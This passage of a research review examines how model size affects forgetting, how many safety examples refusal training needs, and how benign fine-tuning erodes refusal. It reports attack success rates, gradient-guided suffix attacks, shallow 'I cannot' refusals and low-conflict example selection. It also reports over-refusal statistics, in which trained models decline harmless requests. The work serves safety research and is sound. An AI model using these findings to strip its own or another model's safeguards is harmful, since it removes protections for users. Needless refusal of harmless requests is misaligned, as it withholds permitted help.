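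*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) seemed to contradict the result for networks trained from scratch. It found that increasing width, the number of units in each layer, greatly reduced forgetting. Wenger and colleagues then showed that this benefit disappeared with longer training.

Graldi and colleagues reconcile these findings by looking at how much a network's features, the internal patterns of activity it computes from its input, change during training. A network in the lazy regime learns a new task while its features stay almost fixed, whereas one in the rich regime changes its features as it learns. Depending on how the starting parameters and learning rate are scaled with width, features either change less as networks get wider or keep changing by about the same amount. Graldi and colleagues trained networks with both kinds of scaling on a sequence of small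 image-classification tasks, and width reduced forgetting only when the wider networks' features changed less.

They then varied the amount of feature change directly, using a setting that runs from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and rose sharply above it. Extra width helped only below that threshold. Very lazy networks learned new tasks poorly, so the best compromise between learning and forgetting was a setting of about 0.1, whatever the width.

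This also explains why pretraining matters. When the first task covered many classes of image, the network learned features that were useful for later tasks, so further training hardly changed them and width helped again. The same may be true of a large language model learning a task similar to those it has already learned. If the new task requires it to change its features, extra size may not reduce forgetting. These were small image networks, so applying the result to language models with billions of parameters is a guess.

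### A fitted law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, give the most precise account of size for language models. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, for 1,500 runs in total. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and fitted

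$$\text{forgetting} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Forgetting rises with more fine-tuning data and falls with model size.

For computer code, $\alpha$ is 0.61, so the first term gives about a quarter as much forgetting for a model ten times larger. The table shows what the law gives, in nats, for fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of code. A rise of 1 nat means the model's probability for the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

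| Model | Forgetting with no pretraining text mixed in | Forgetting with 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.62 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.12 nats | 0.06 nats |

On scientific papers, the smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress. Bethune and colleagues suspect that a small model must split its limited capacity between the old task and the new one, while a large model has room for both.

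Mixing in 1% of pretraining text helps the small model most, and it takes very little text, about 600,000 tokens in one run. Whether replaying a little safety data also protects refusal is a separate question.

The constant $E$ contributes about 0.05 nats to the loss in every cell, regardless of model size. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that final stage. So the law's measure of forgetting includes some loss that has little to do with the new task.

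These models differed in more than size. Bethune and colleagues pretrained each on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also fine-tuned the two largest models at three-tenths of the learning rate of the other three, which would reduce forgetting by itself. A law fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, predicted the two larger models' loss on pretraining text with an average error of 0.83%, which is some evidence that the lower rate had little effect. But on a loss of 3 nats that error is 0.025 nats, or about a fifth of the largest model's forgetting in the table, so the test could miss a moderate effect.

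*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) studied models closer to those in use and also found less forgetting in larger ones after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Forgetting after this training was low to moderate. When developers continued pretraining on a specialized subject, model size made only a marginal difference to forgetting.

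### How the learning rate changes the comparison

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found a far larger gap between small and large models. They used Pythia, a family of open models that share the same pretraining data, and trained each one on 40 million tokens of Korean. They then measured how much worse each model became at predicting English and computer code. The 160-million-parameter model worsened by 3.1 nats, and the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.10.

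However, those two figures come from different learning rates. The smallest model's figure comes from a rate ten times higher, at which its training collapsed. The other runs allow a comparison at matching rates.

| Learning rate | Forgetting at 160 million parameters | Forgetting at 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.49 nats | under 0.025 nats |
| 0.00003 | 1.45 nats | 0.10 nats |
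| 0.0003 | 3.1 nats | 6.0 nats |

At the two lower learning rates, the large model still forgets far less than the small one, by a factor of about 14 at 0.00003. At the highest rate, it forgets about twice as much and ends up worse at Korean than when it started. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models need lower learning rates. A rate chosen for small models can therefore make large ones appear prone to forgetting.

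Larger models also do not forget less at every step up in size. At matching rates, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model forgot slightly more than the 410-million-parameter one after training on mathematics (0.056 against 0.043 nats), about the same after training on code (0.083 against 0.080), and less after training on Korean (0.51 against 0.66).

Han and colleagues argue that the largest models forget little because 40 million tokens is very little training for their size, about 0.003 tokens per parameter for the largest model compared with 0.25 for the smallest. In longer runs, the largest model's forgetting grew from 0.044 nats at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 120 million, then stayed flat up to 160 million, still far below the small model's. The model with 6.9 billion parameters also levelled off, at about 0.31 nats. The hypothesis is about how many examples it takes to remove a behaviour,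 so comparing models at equal numbers of tokens is more relevant than comparing them at equal tokens per parameter.

The Pythia models all saw the same pretraining text, so the smallest had about 75 times as many pretraining tokens per parameter as the largest. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining can leave a model worse off after later training. Its theoretical analysis implies that the damage is greatest when the later task is unlike the pretraining data, as Korean is for a model trained mostly on English. Some of the small model's forgetting may come from long pretraining rather than from its size. Ramasesh and colleagues, however, found that more pretraining data made networks more resistant to forgetting. Both results could hold if extra data helps up to a point and hurts beyond it.

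Much of the forgetting in the Korean runs also has a cause that may not apply to the loss of refusal. Korean text contains few English words, so each training step slightly lowers the probability of all the English words that did not appear. Han and colleagues froze the output parameters most affected by this, and forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five settings. When they fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing all the output parameters reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Fine-tuning an English-language model on English mathematics problems is much more like the Pythia runs than the Korean ones.

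### Comparing models at equal gains

Low forgetting is impressive only if the model has also learned the new task, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new. When Han and colleagues penalized a small Qwen model for departing from its original outputs, the penalty removed about 96% of its forgetting but also at least 95% of its learning.

Suppose training on 1,000 examples raises a small model's score on a new task by 10 points and lowers its score on old tasks by 2, while the same examples raise a large model's score by 30 points and lower its old-task score by 4. These numbers are invented. The large model has forgotten twice as much per example, which is the relevant measure for estimating how many unrelated examples it takes to weaken an old skill. But it has also learned three times as much. To compare how much the models forget for the same amount of learning, we need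 to stop the large one when it too has gained 10 points. It is more stable than the small model if it has lost less than 2 points by then, and less stable if it has lost more.

Neither of the large comparisons above does this. Bethune and colleagues stopped each model at its own best score on the new text, and Han and colleagues gave each model the same number of tokens.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. For each size, they measured the best accuracy a model could keep on old tasks at each level of accuracy in chemistry. The larger models started out better at the old tasks, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes. Reaching high accuracy in chemistry required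 a substantial loss of accuracy on the old tasks.

This result is the strongest evidence here against the idea that size prevents forgetting, though it covers one task and less than a fivefold range of sizes. It also applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from an outside source. With reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours the correct ones, the 3-billion-parameter model learned new tasks with little forgetting.

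Shenfeld and colleagues trace that difference to how far training moves the model's outputs. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

which is the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$. It requires no data from the old tasks. They tested it first on a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits and checked how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models a similar curve explained 71%.

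The distance the parameters moved predicted forgetting much less well. Even when weighted by Fisher information, as in the curvature argument, it explained only 58% of the variation in the small network. The Fisher approximation is meant for small parameter changes, so it may fail once training has gone far enough to cause serious forgetting.

If forgetting depends mainly on how far a model's outputs move, as Shenfeld and colleagues' law holds, a larger model may forget less because its answers to the new task are already nearly correct and have less far to move. But it also learns more from each example, so its outputs move further each time. If a small and a large model need the same total change to master a task, the large one learns and forgets faster by the same factor. The ratio of the training needed to remove safety behavior to the training needed to instill it would then be the same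 for both models. Shenfeld and colleagues have not tested their law on the largest models, and they do not know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old skills.

Lower pretraining loss does not guarantee that a model will forget less when fine-tuned to the same performance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared small models from two pretraining methods, one of which favours parameter settings where small changes do little damage. After fine-tuning to the same performance, the models from that method forgot less, even though their pretraining loss was similar or worse.

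### Why refusal may behave differently

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a model keeps what it learned in pretraining, and later training often gives the model more practice with that knowledge. For example, training on mathematics problems written in English gives a model constant practice in English grammar and in following an argument. The problems include no harmful requests, so the model gets no practice in refusing them.

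Average loss is also a poor way to detect damage to a narrow behaviour. Suppose one token in 100,000 determines whether a model refuses or complies, and fine-tuning raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. The model may then comply with almost everything, but its average loss will have risen by only 0.00005 nats. None of the experiments above could detect a change that small.

A more basic problem is that safety training moves a model away from its pretrained behaviour. If fine-tuning moved the model back toward that behaviour, it would lose refusal while getting slightly better at predicting pretraining text, which would count as less forgetting by Bethune and colleagues' measure. The data-volume argument predicts this kind of reversal. Larger models may therefore retain more of their pretraining and, for the same reason, lose refusal more easily.

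The closest parallel to safety training is probably Tirumala and colleagues' held-out batch, a small amount of text that the model learned late and then gradually forgot during further training. Larger models retained more of it. But the later training used the same kind of text as the batch, and Graldi and colleagues found that networks forget much less when successive tasks are similar. Ordinary fine-tuning data usually doesn't resemble refusal training, so it doesn't give refusal the same protection.

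## Whether larger models need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour

Larger models probably need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour, but the best evidence comes from classifiers, such as spam filters, trained to withstand manipulated inputs. Researchers have often measured how refusal rises with the number of safety examples in a single chat model, but they have rarely compared models of different sizes this way.

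### How many examples refusal takes

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones, each paired with a safe answer, usually a refusal. With no safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. As few as 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful.

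In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) repeated this in smaller steps with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table shows how often the model then answered harmful requests written to get past its refusals.

| Safety examples added, chosen at random | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% |
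| 350 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% |

The first 250 examples lower the rate by about 44 points and the next 750 by only 7. Interpolating between the rows suggests that about 140 examples halve the rate and about 390 bring it down to 10%. The number needed also depends on which examples the developer picks. With 100 clear refusals spread evenly over the categories of harm, the rate was 31.4% instead of 38.7%.

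Estimates of how many examples are enough vary widely. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1% with 1,000, and barely changed with more. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) needed at least 60,000 examples for its best safety results, or about 13,000 with a carefully chosen mixture. Different tests and standards probably explain much of this gap. Even after refusal levels off, extra examples may help it survive later training, as *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found.

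Most of these experiments also change the number of training steps along with the number of examples, so some of the benefit of extra examples could come from the extra steps. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which trained a small Qwen model on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, points out that a larger dataset means more steps when the training schedule is fixed.

### Excessive refusal

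A model that refuses everything would pass any test of refusal, so the number of examples needed to teach safe behaviour means little unless the model still answers harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resemble harmful ones. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of the questions.

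The amount of data that causes over-refusal varies between models. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one preferred and one rejected. With close to 4,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of harmless requests, while the 8B version had hardly changed. With 50,000 pairs, the 8B version refused 35% on the same test and 70% on a harder one. If larger models learn more from each example, they may well learn to over-refuse sooner too. But Qwen2.5 72B stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs, so size can't fully explain the difference.

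Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (*aiXamine*, 2026) found a correlation of −0.39 across 121 models between resisting disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This trade-off is fairly weak, and developers can reduce it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the safety dataset from 256 to 2,048 examples. At every dataset size, models trained only on explanations of why a request was a problem refused harmless requests less often than models trained on refusal statements. Training on plenty of ordinary data may also help. *Llama 2* (2023) reports no notable loss of helpfulness when Meta's developers added up to about 100,000 safety examples to 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour.

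### Adversarial training at many sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes. The researchers used adversarial training, which means attacking a model and then training it on the inputs that fooled it, with the correct answers. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, all converted into classifiers that choose between two labels.

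The models had six tasks. Four were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, checking whether two passwords matched and saying which of two words was longer. The other two used human judgements of which answers were more helpful or more harmless. The main attack adds ten tokens to the end of an input and uses the model's gradients to keep swapping them until the model gets the label wrong. For example, the model might then label a spam email as legitimate.

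In each round of training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach any given rate.

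Some of the larger models' advantage per round in that comparison may come from training on harder examples. The attack grew from 8 to 64 search steps over each model's full run, which lasted 5 rounds for the largest model and 60 for the smallest. By round five, the largest model was therefore training against 64-step attacks and the smallest against attacks of about 13 steps.

An earlier account of the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, avoids this problem because models of all sizes, from about 7 million to 1 billion parameters, trained against the same 10-step attack. The researchers then tested them on film reviews with a 30-step attack. The larger models cut the attack success rate to 50% after three rounds, or 600 new attacked examples, while the smaller ones took about ten rounds, or 2,000 examples. So larger models do seem to need fewer examples, roughly a third as many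 in this case.

It is less clear that larger models learn faster. Howe and colleagues report that within each family, models of all sizes improved at similar rates from wherever they started. They plotted this against adversarial training computation as a share of pretraining computation, and for Pythia an equal share corresponds to roughly the same number of examples at every size. A larger model could therefore need fewer examples to reach a threshold mainly because it started closer to it, not because it learned more from each example.

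### Why fewer examples can cost more computation

Although the larger models needed fewer rounds, they used more computation to reach the same robustness. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so each example takes about 1,500 times as much computation in the 11.6-billion-parameter model as in the 7.6-million-parameter one. The larger model would need to train on about 1,500 times fewer examples to use the same amount of training computation. Finding the attacks also takes more computation in a larger model, because every search step runs the model.

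More generally, if the number of examples needed falls with model size $N$ as $N^{-p}$, the computation needed changes as $N^{1-p}$. With $p = 0.3$, a model ten times larger needs half as many examples but five times as much computation. Safety training takes less computation in larger models only if $p$ is above 1.

Larger models cost more to train per example, but this increase cancels out of the cost ratio because it applies to both safety training and the fine-tuning that removes it. The cost of searching for attacks doesn't cancel, because ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent step.

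Howe and colleagues also compared the computation that attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation, but less than double, to keep a 2% success rate. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack. These results don't show how the effort of removing safety training compares with the effort of instilling it, because the attacker in this study searches for a better input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas removal changes them.

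### How safe models of different sizes end up

Two results from 2026 cover chat models of many sizes, but both measure how safe the models end up rather than how many examples they needed. Deniz and colleagues argue that models need at least about 4 billion parameters to be safe, and that increasing size beyond that brings diminishing returns. In the Qwen3.5 family, their overall score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but is only about 3 points higher at 27 billion.

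The overall score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy, privacy and secure code, so it is only a rough measure of refusal. The score for safety alignment alone was 86.6 at 9 billion parameters and 85.6 at 27 billion. Scores could level off like this even if larger models needed far fewer examples. If a developer trains every size on more than enough safety data, they will all end up near the same level, whether they reached it after 500 examples or 5,000.

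Other tests don't show the initial rise. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the size of small models and average attack success (0.11). Larger models tended to do worse against two attacks that use meaningful text, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50.

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their safety error averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of wrong refusals on a fourth. It fell by 15.56 to 30.42 percentage points, partly depending on each model's starting error. Training cut the error by at least 90% in both the 4-billion-parameter model, from 22.58% to 1.69%, and the 8-billion-parameter model, from 19.57% to 1.88%. Chen and colleagues didn't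 vary the amount of training data, so their results don't show how many examples each model needed to learn safe behaviour.

Their theory does suggest one way that size could affect the count. In the standard form of this training, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each request, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are unsafe, they score the same and the model learns nothing about safety from the comparison. When each answer is safe with probability $p_s$, the chance of a useful mixture is

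$$1 - p_s^G - (1-p_s)^G$$

If a model answers safely 10% of the time and gives eight answers per request, 57% of requests produce a useful mix of safe and unsafe answers. If it answers safely 1% of the time, about 8% do, so it needs roughly seven times as many requests to get the same number of useful comparisons. A larger model that starts out safer would therefore need fewer requests. Chen and colleagues' method depends less on how often the model already answers safely, because it also trains on safe reference answers.

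### Disguised requests

A model can learn to refuse a plain request and still answer it when it is disguised, for example as part of a role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) collected between 830 and 1,330 such cases for each model it trained. Even rephrasing a question as an instruction can matter. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions did.

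Models can learn to resist disguised harmful requests without much more data. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying, and 500 examples were enough for strong resistance. But resistance to one kind of disguise is a poor predictor of resistance to others. Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst scores across categories of disguised request.

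Larger models may generalize somewhat further. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against tokens at the end of an input, then tested them with the tokens placed 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the tokens were at the start of the input.

The results conflict on whether larger models gain more protection against an attack method they weren't trained on. After training against random tokens, the smaller models gained more protection against the gradient-guided attack than the larger ones did. In the earlier account of the project, only the larger models gained protection, but those tests used a weaker attack.

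### Refusal training at more than one size

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues come closest to measuring how the number of examples needed to teach refusal changes with model size. They compared Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion, testing them on topics and ways of disguising harmful requests that were absent from training. Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5 7B kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so the larger Qwen2.5 model levelled off sooner than the smaller one.

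Model family mattered more than size, however. After 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen2.5 72B. Pham and colleagues found similar differences among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 safety examples, average harm on a scale from 0 to 4 ranged from 0.72 for Mistral to 1.80 for Llama 3.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained the two sizes differently. They trained the large models with ten times the learning rate and 64 examples per update instead of 8, so 2,000 examples meant about 31 updates for a large model and 250 for a small one. They trained each model on requests it had answered unsafely, so every model had a different dataset. All four models had already received safety training from their developers. The results therefore show how many examples it takes to strengthen existing refusals, which may be far fewer than it takes to teach a model to refuse in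 the first place.

Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models and found very similar results for LLaMA at 7 and 13 billion parameters. With $p = 0.3$, the larger model would need only about 17% fewer examples, a difference too small to detect when the numbers of examples tested jump from 500 to 1,000. They say they don't know whether the number needed stays constant as model size changes.

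Only three of these projects, by Bianchi and colleagues, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, and Howe and colleagues, vary both model size and the amount of safety data. The first two cover at most two sizes per family, and the third trained classifiers instead of teaching chat models to refuse. None of them counted the examples needed to remove what the models had learned, so their results don't give the ratio of examples needed for removal to examples needed for learning at any model size.

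## How quickly refusal fades under ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals within 100 examples, or leave them almost intact after thousands. Early evidence that harmless data can weaken refusal came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-4 then graded each model's answers to 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increase was somewhat smaller for both models after training on Dolly.

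Refusals faded most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the loss worse, but extra passes over the data did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues suspect this is because an overfitted model answers all requests less well, including harmful ones.

### An early jump and a plateau

A single measurement after a full pass can't show when the refusals disappeared, so Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on datasets of 100 to 5,000 benign examples. In one test, they first gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Its attack success rate was then 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was 66.96%. With 5,000 examples it was 67.88%, less than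 one percentage point higher.

Fine-tuning all the parameters of three other versions of the model produced the same pattern, but fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did not.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | All parameters, 100 examples | All parameters, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
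| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly. Its three versions answered 64% to 72% of harmful requests after all their parameters were fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 58% to 69% after 5,000.

With a curve like this, the removal count depends heavily on the threshold. If safety counts as lost when the DPO model answers half of the harmful requests, removal took at most 100 examples. If the threshold is 70%, 5,000 examples were not enough. The first figure is only an upper limit because 100 was the smallest dataset size. A model that crossed the threshold after 20 examples would look the same as one that crossed it after 90, but if both had the same installation count, the first model's ratio of installation to removal examples would be 4.5 times as high.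 The average loss per example also varies with dataset size, from 0.67 points for the small dataset to 0.014 for the large one.

To find how many examples it takes to remove refusal, researchers would have to test the model several times within the first 100 examples. In the runs that trained all parameters, those 100 examples amounted to only 25 updates, because the model saw each one five times in batches of 20. The results for 100 and 5,000 examples come from separate runs, so they don't show how refusal faded over a single run.

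The plateau may also hide further damage. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model in that state may fail to produce a usable harmful answer even if it has stopped refusing. The early damage also extended beyond safety, since the score was already down to 55.0% after 100 examples. Qwen2.5 lost less than 5 points at that stage, which fits Guo and colleagues' description of mild damage to general ability much better.

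How far refusal falls also depends on the test. In the table, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples was far less safe after fine-tuning than the released model was before it. On a second set of harmful requests, the extra safety training cut the attack success rate from 55% to 10%, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised it back to 53%, close to the released model's rate.

### A slow start at a low learning rate

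*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Alignment Instability Condition and derived the fourth-power law from it. The plateau is consistent with the paper's prediction of slow damage that then accelerates, because the law covers only early training and an attack success rate can't rise forever. The early jump doesn't confirm the prediction, because Guo and colleagues report no measurements within those first 25 updates.

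*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives a more detailed curve for Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA on 5,000 Dolly examples at a learning rate of 0.000005, a fortieth of the rate in the LoRA runs above. The researchers tracked a safety score from an automated grader and how far the parameters had moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the parameters made most of that move, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Llama 2's score also fell in two phases, but Llama 3.1's fell more evenly on Alpaca. The decline did not level off early as the dataset grew. Qwen3-8B's final score was 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 with 50,000.

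The fourth-power law predicts a slow start followed by a collapse, but the movement of the parameters fits less well. In the theory, drift into the sensitive directions speeds up, whereas here the drift was fastest at the start. This doesn't rule out the law, because the direction of harmful training may differ from the theory's sensitive directions. A simpler explanation is that refusal has a tipping point. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so a refusal could become steadily less likely without any visible change until another opening became more likely.

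### The first few words of an answer

Refusal may fade so quickly partly because it depends on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of each answer. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue an apology, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model likely to start with one.

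Researchers measured the KL divergence between the pretrained and safety-trained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answer. Suppose a pretrained model starts a harmful answer to 60% of requests and finishes 90% of the ones it starts, so that it gives a harmful answer to 54% of requests. If safety training cuts the first probability to 1% and leaves the second alone, the total falls to 0.9%. Later training then only has to restore the opening. Ordinary instruction data may well push the model that way, because its answers usually go straight to the content.

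Qi and colleagues also tested the idea by penalizing changes to the first five tokens while they fine-tuned Llama 2 on dialogue summaries. The attack success rate was 3.2% afterward, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Safety training can also be made to affect later tokens more strongly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

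### Whether a few examples do the damage

Another explanation is that only a few benign examples weaken refusal, because their gradients happen to point the same way as those of harmful examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three versions of Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal, as ranked by each of two earlier methods. With the first method, the three versions ended with attack success rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, the rates were 62% to 71%, and the version with the most safety training had a higher rate after fine-tuning on low-conflict examples than on random ones.

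Fine-tuning examples that conflict with refusal can make the loss of refusal worse, but removing the most conflicting ones doesn't prevent it. The rankings are only relative, though, so even the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may conflict with refusal to some extent.

The choice of examples mattered far more in the LoRA experiments of *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. The paper scored each example by whether a training step on it would move the parameters more toward a harmful model or a safe one, then trained separate models on groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate ranged from 71.3% to 2.6% across the Dolly groups, and Llama 3.1's ranged from 65.8% to 0.4% across the Alpaca groups. The number of benign examples needed to remove refusal could therefore vary widely even within one dataset.

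### Recognizing harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads to a refusal, which they call a failure of routing. To look for this failure, they took the model's internal state at each layer, just before the first word of the answer, and converted it into a prediction of that word. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the score for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and higher.

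They then copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. It would have restored the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred, because the final state almost completely determines the next word. Copying earlier states had less effect, which suggests that later layers contributed to the change. But they copied the state at only one position in the text, so later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's states for the words of the request.

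Their other evidence is that refusal comes back easily. Starting the answer with an apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. They argue that an apology adds no knowledge of safety, so that knowledge must have survived. But an apology had the same effect on pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training to preserve. Retraining is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000.

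In both the routing account and the one based on opening words, fine-tuning changes the model's decision to refuse but leaves most of its knowledge about harm in place. If this is right, a low removal count shows that the decision is easy to change, and the model may have forgotten very little.

### Flat curvature and sharp directions

According to the curvature argument, safety is concentrated in a few directions in which small parameter changes do great damage. Springer and colleagues tested for this concentration by calculating Fisher information from 100 safe answers. In each part of the network they examined, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern. In the released Llama 3.1, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

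But they also found that extra safety training made the model much flatter, with sensitivity in the sharpest direction falling about a hundredfold across most layers. The two findings are compatible, because sensitivity can be concentrated in a few directions even when there is little of it overall. The flattening is still awkward for the theory, though. The same parameter change should now do a hundredth of the damage, so the extra safety training should have made refusal much harder to remove.

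Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning sharpens the model again in the parts that matter for refusal. After 100 benign examples, sensitivity for refusals had risen 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sensitivity for those questions had risen only 1.2-fold in that component. Most middle layers kept getting flatter.

This sharpening may not cause the loss of refusal, because the method of estimating sensitivity could by itself produce both the fall after safety training and the rise after fine-tuning. The estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. For a choice between two words, the estimate is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the refusing word. If safety training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95, the estimate falls a hundredfold.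 The requests also came from the same set as the safety training, so the model had probably learned those refusals especially well. When fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, the estimate rises again. The sharpening may therefore be a result of lost refusal, although this wouldn't explain why it appears mainly in the last layer.

### Several tasks in a row

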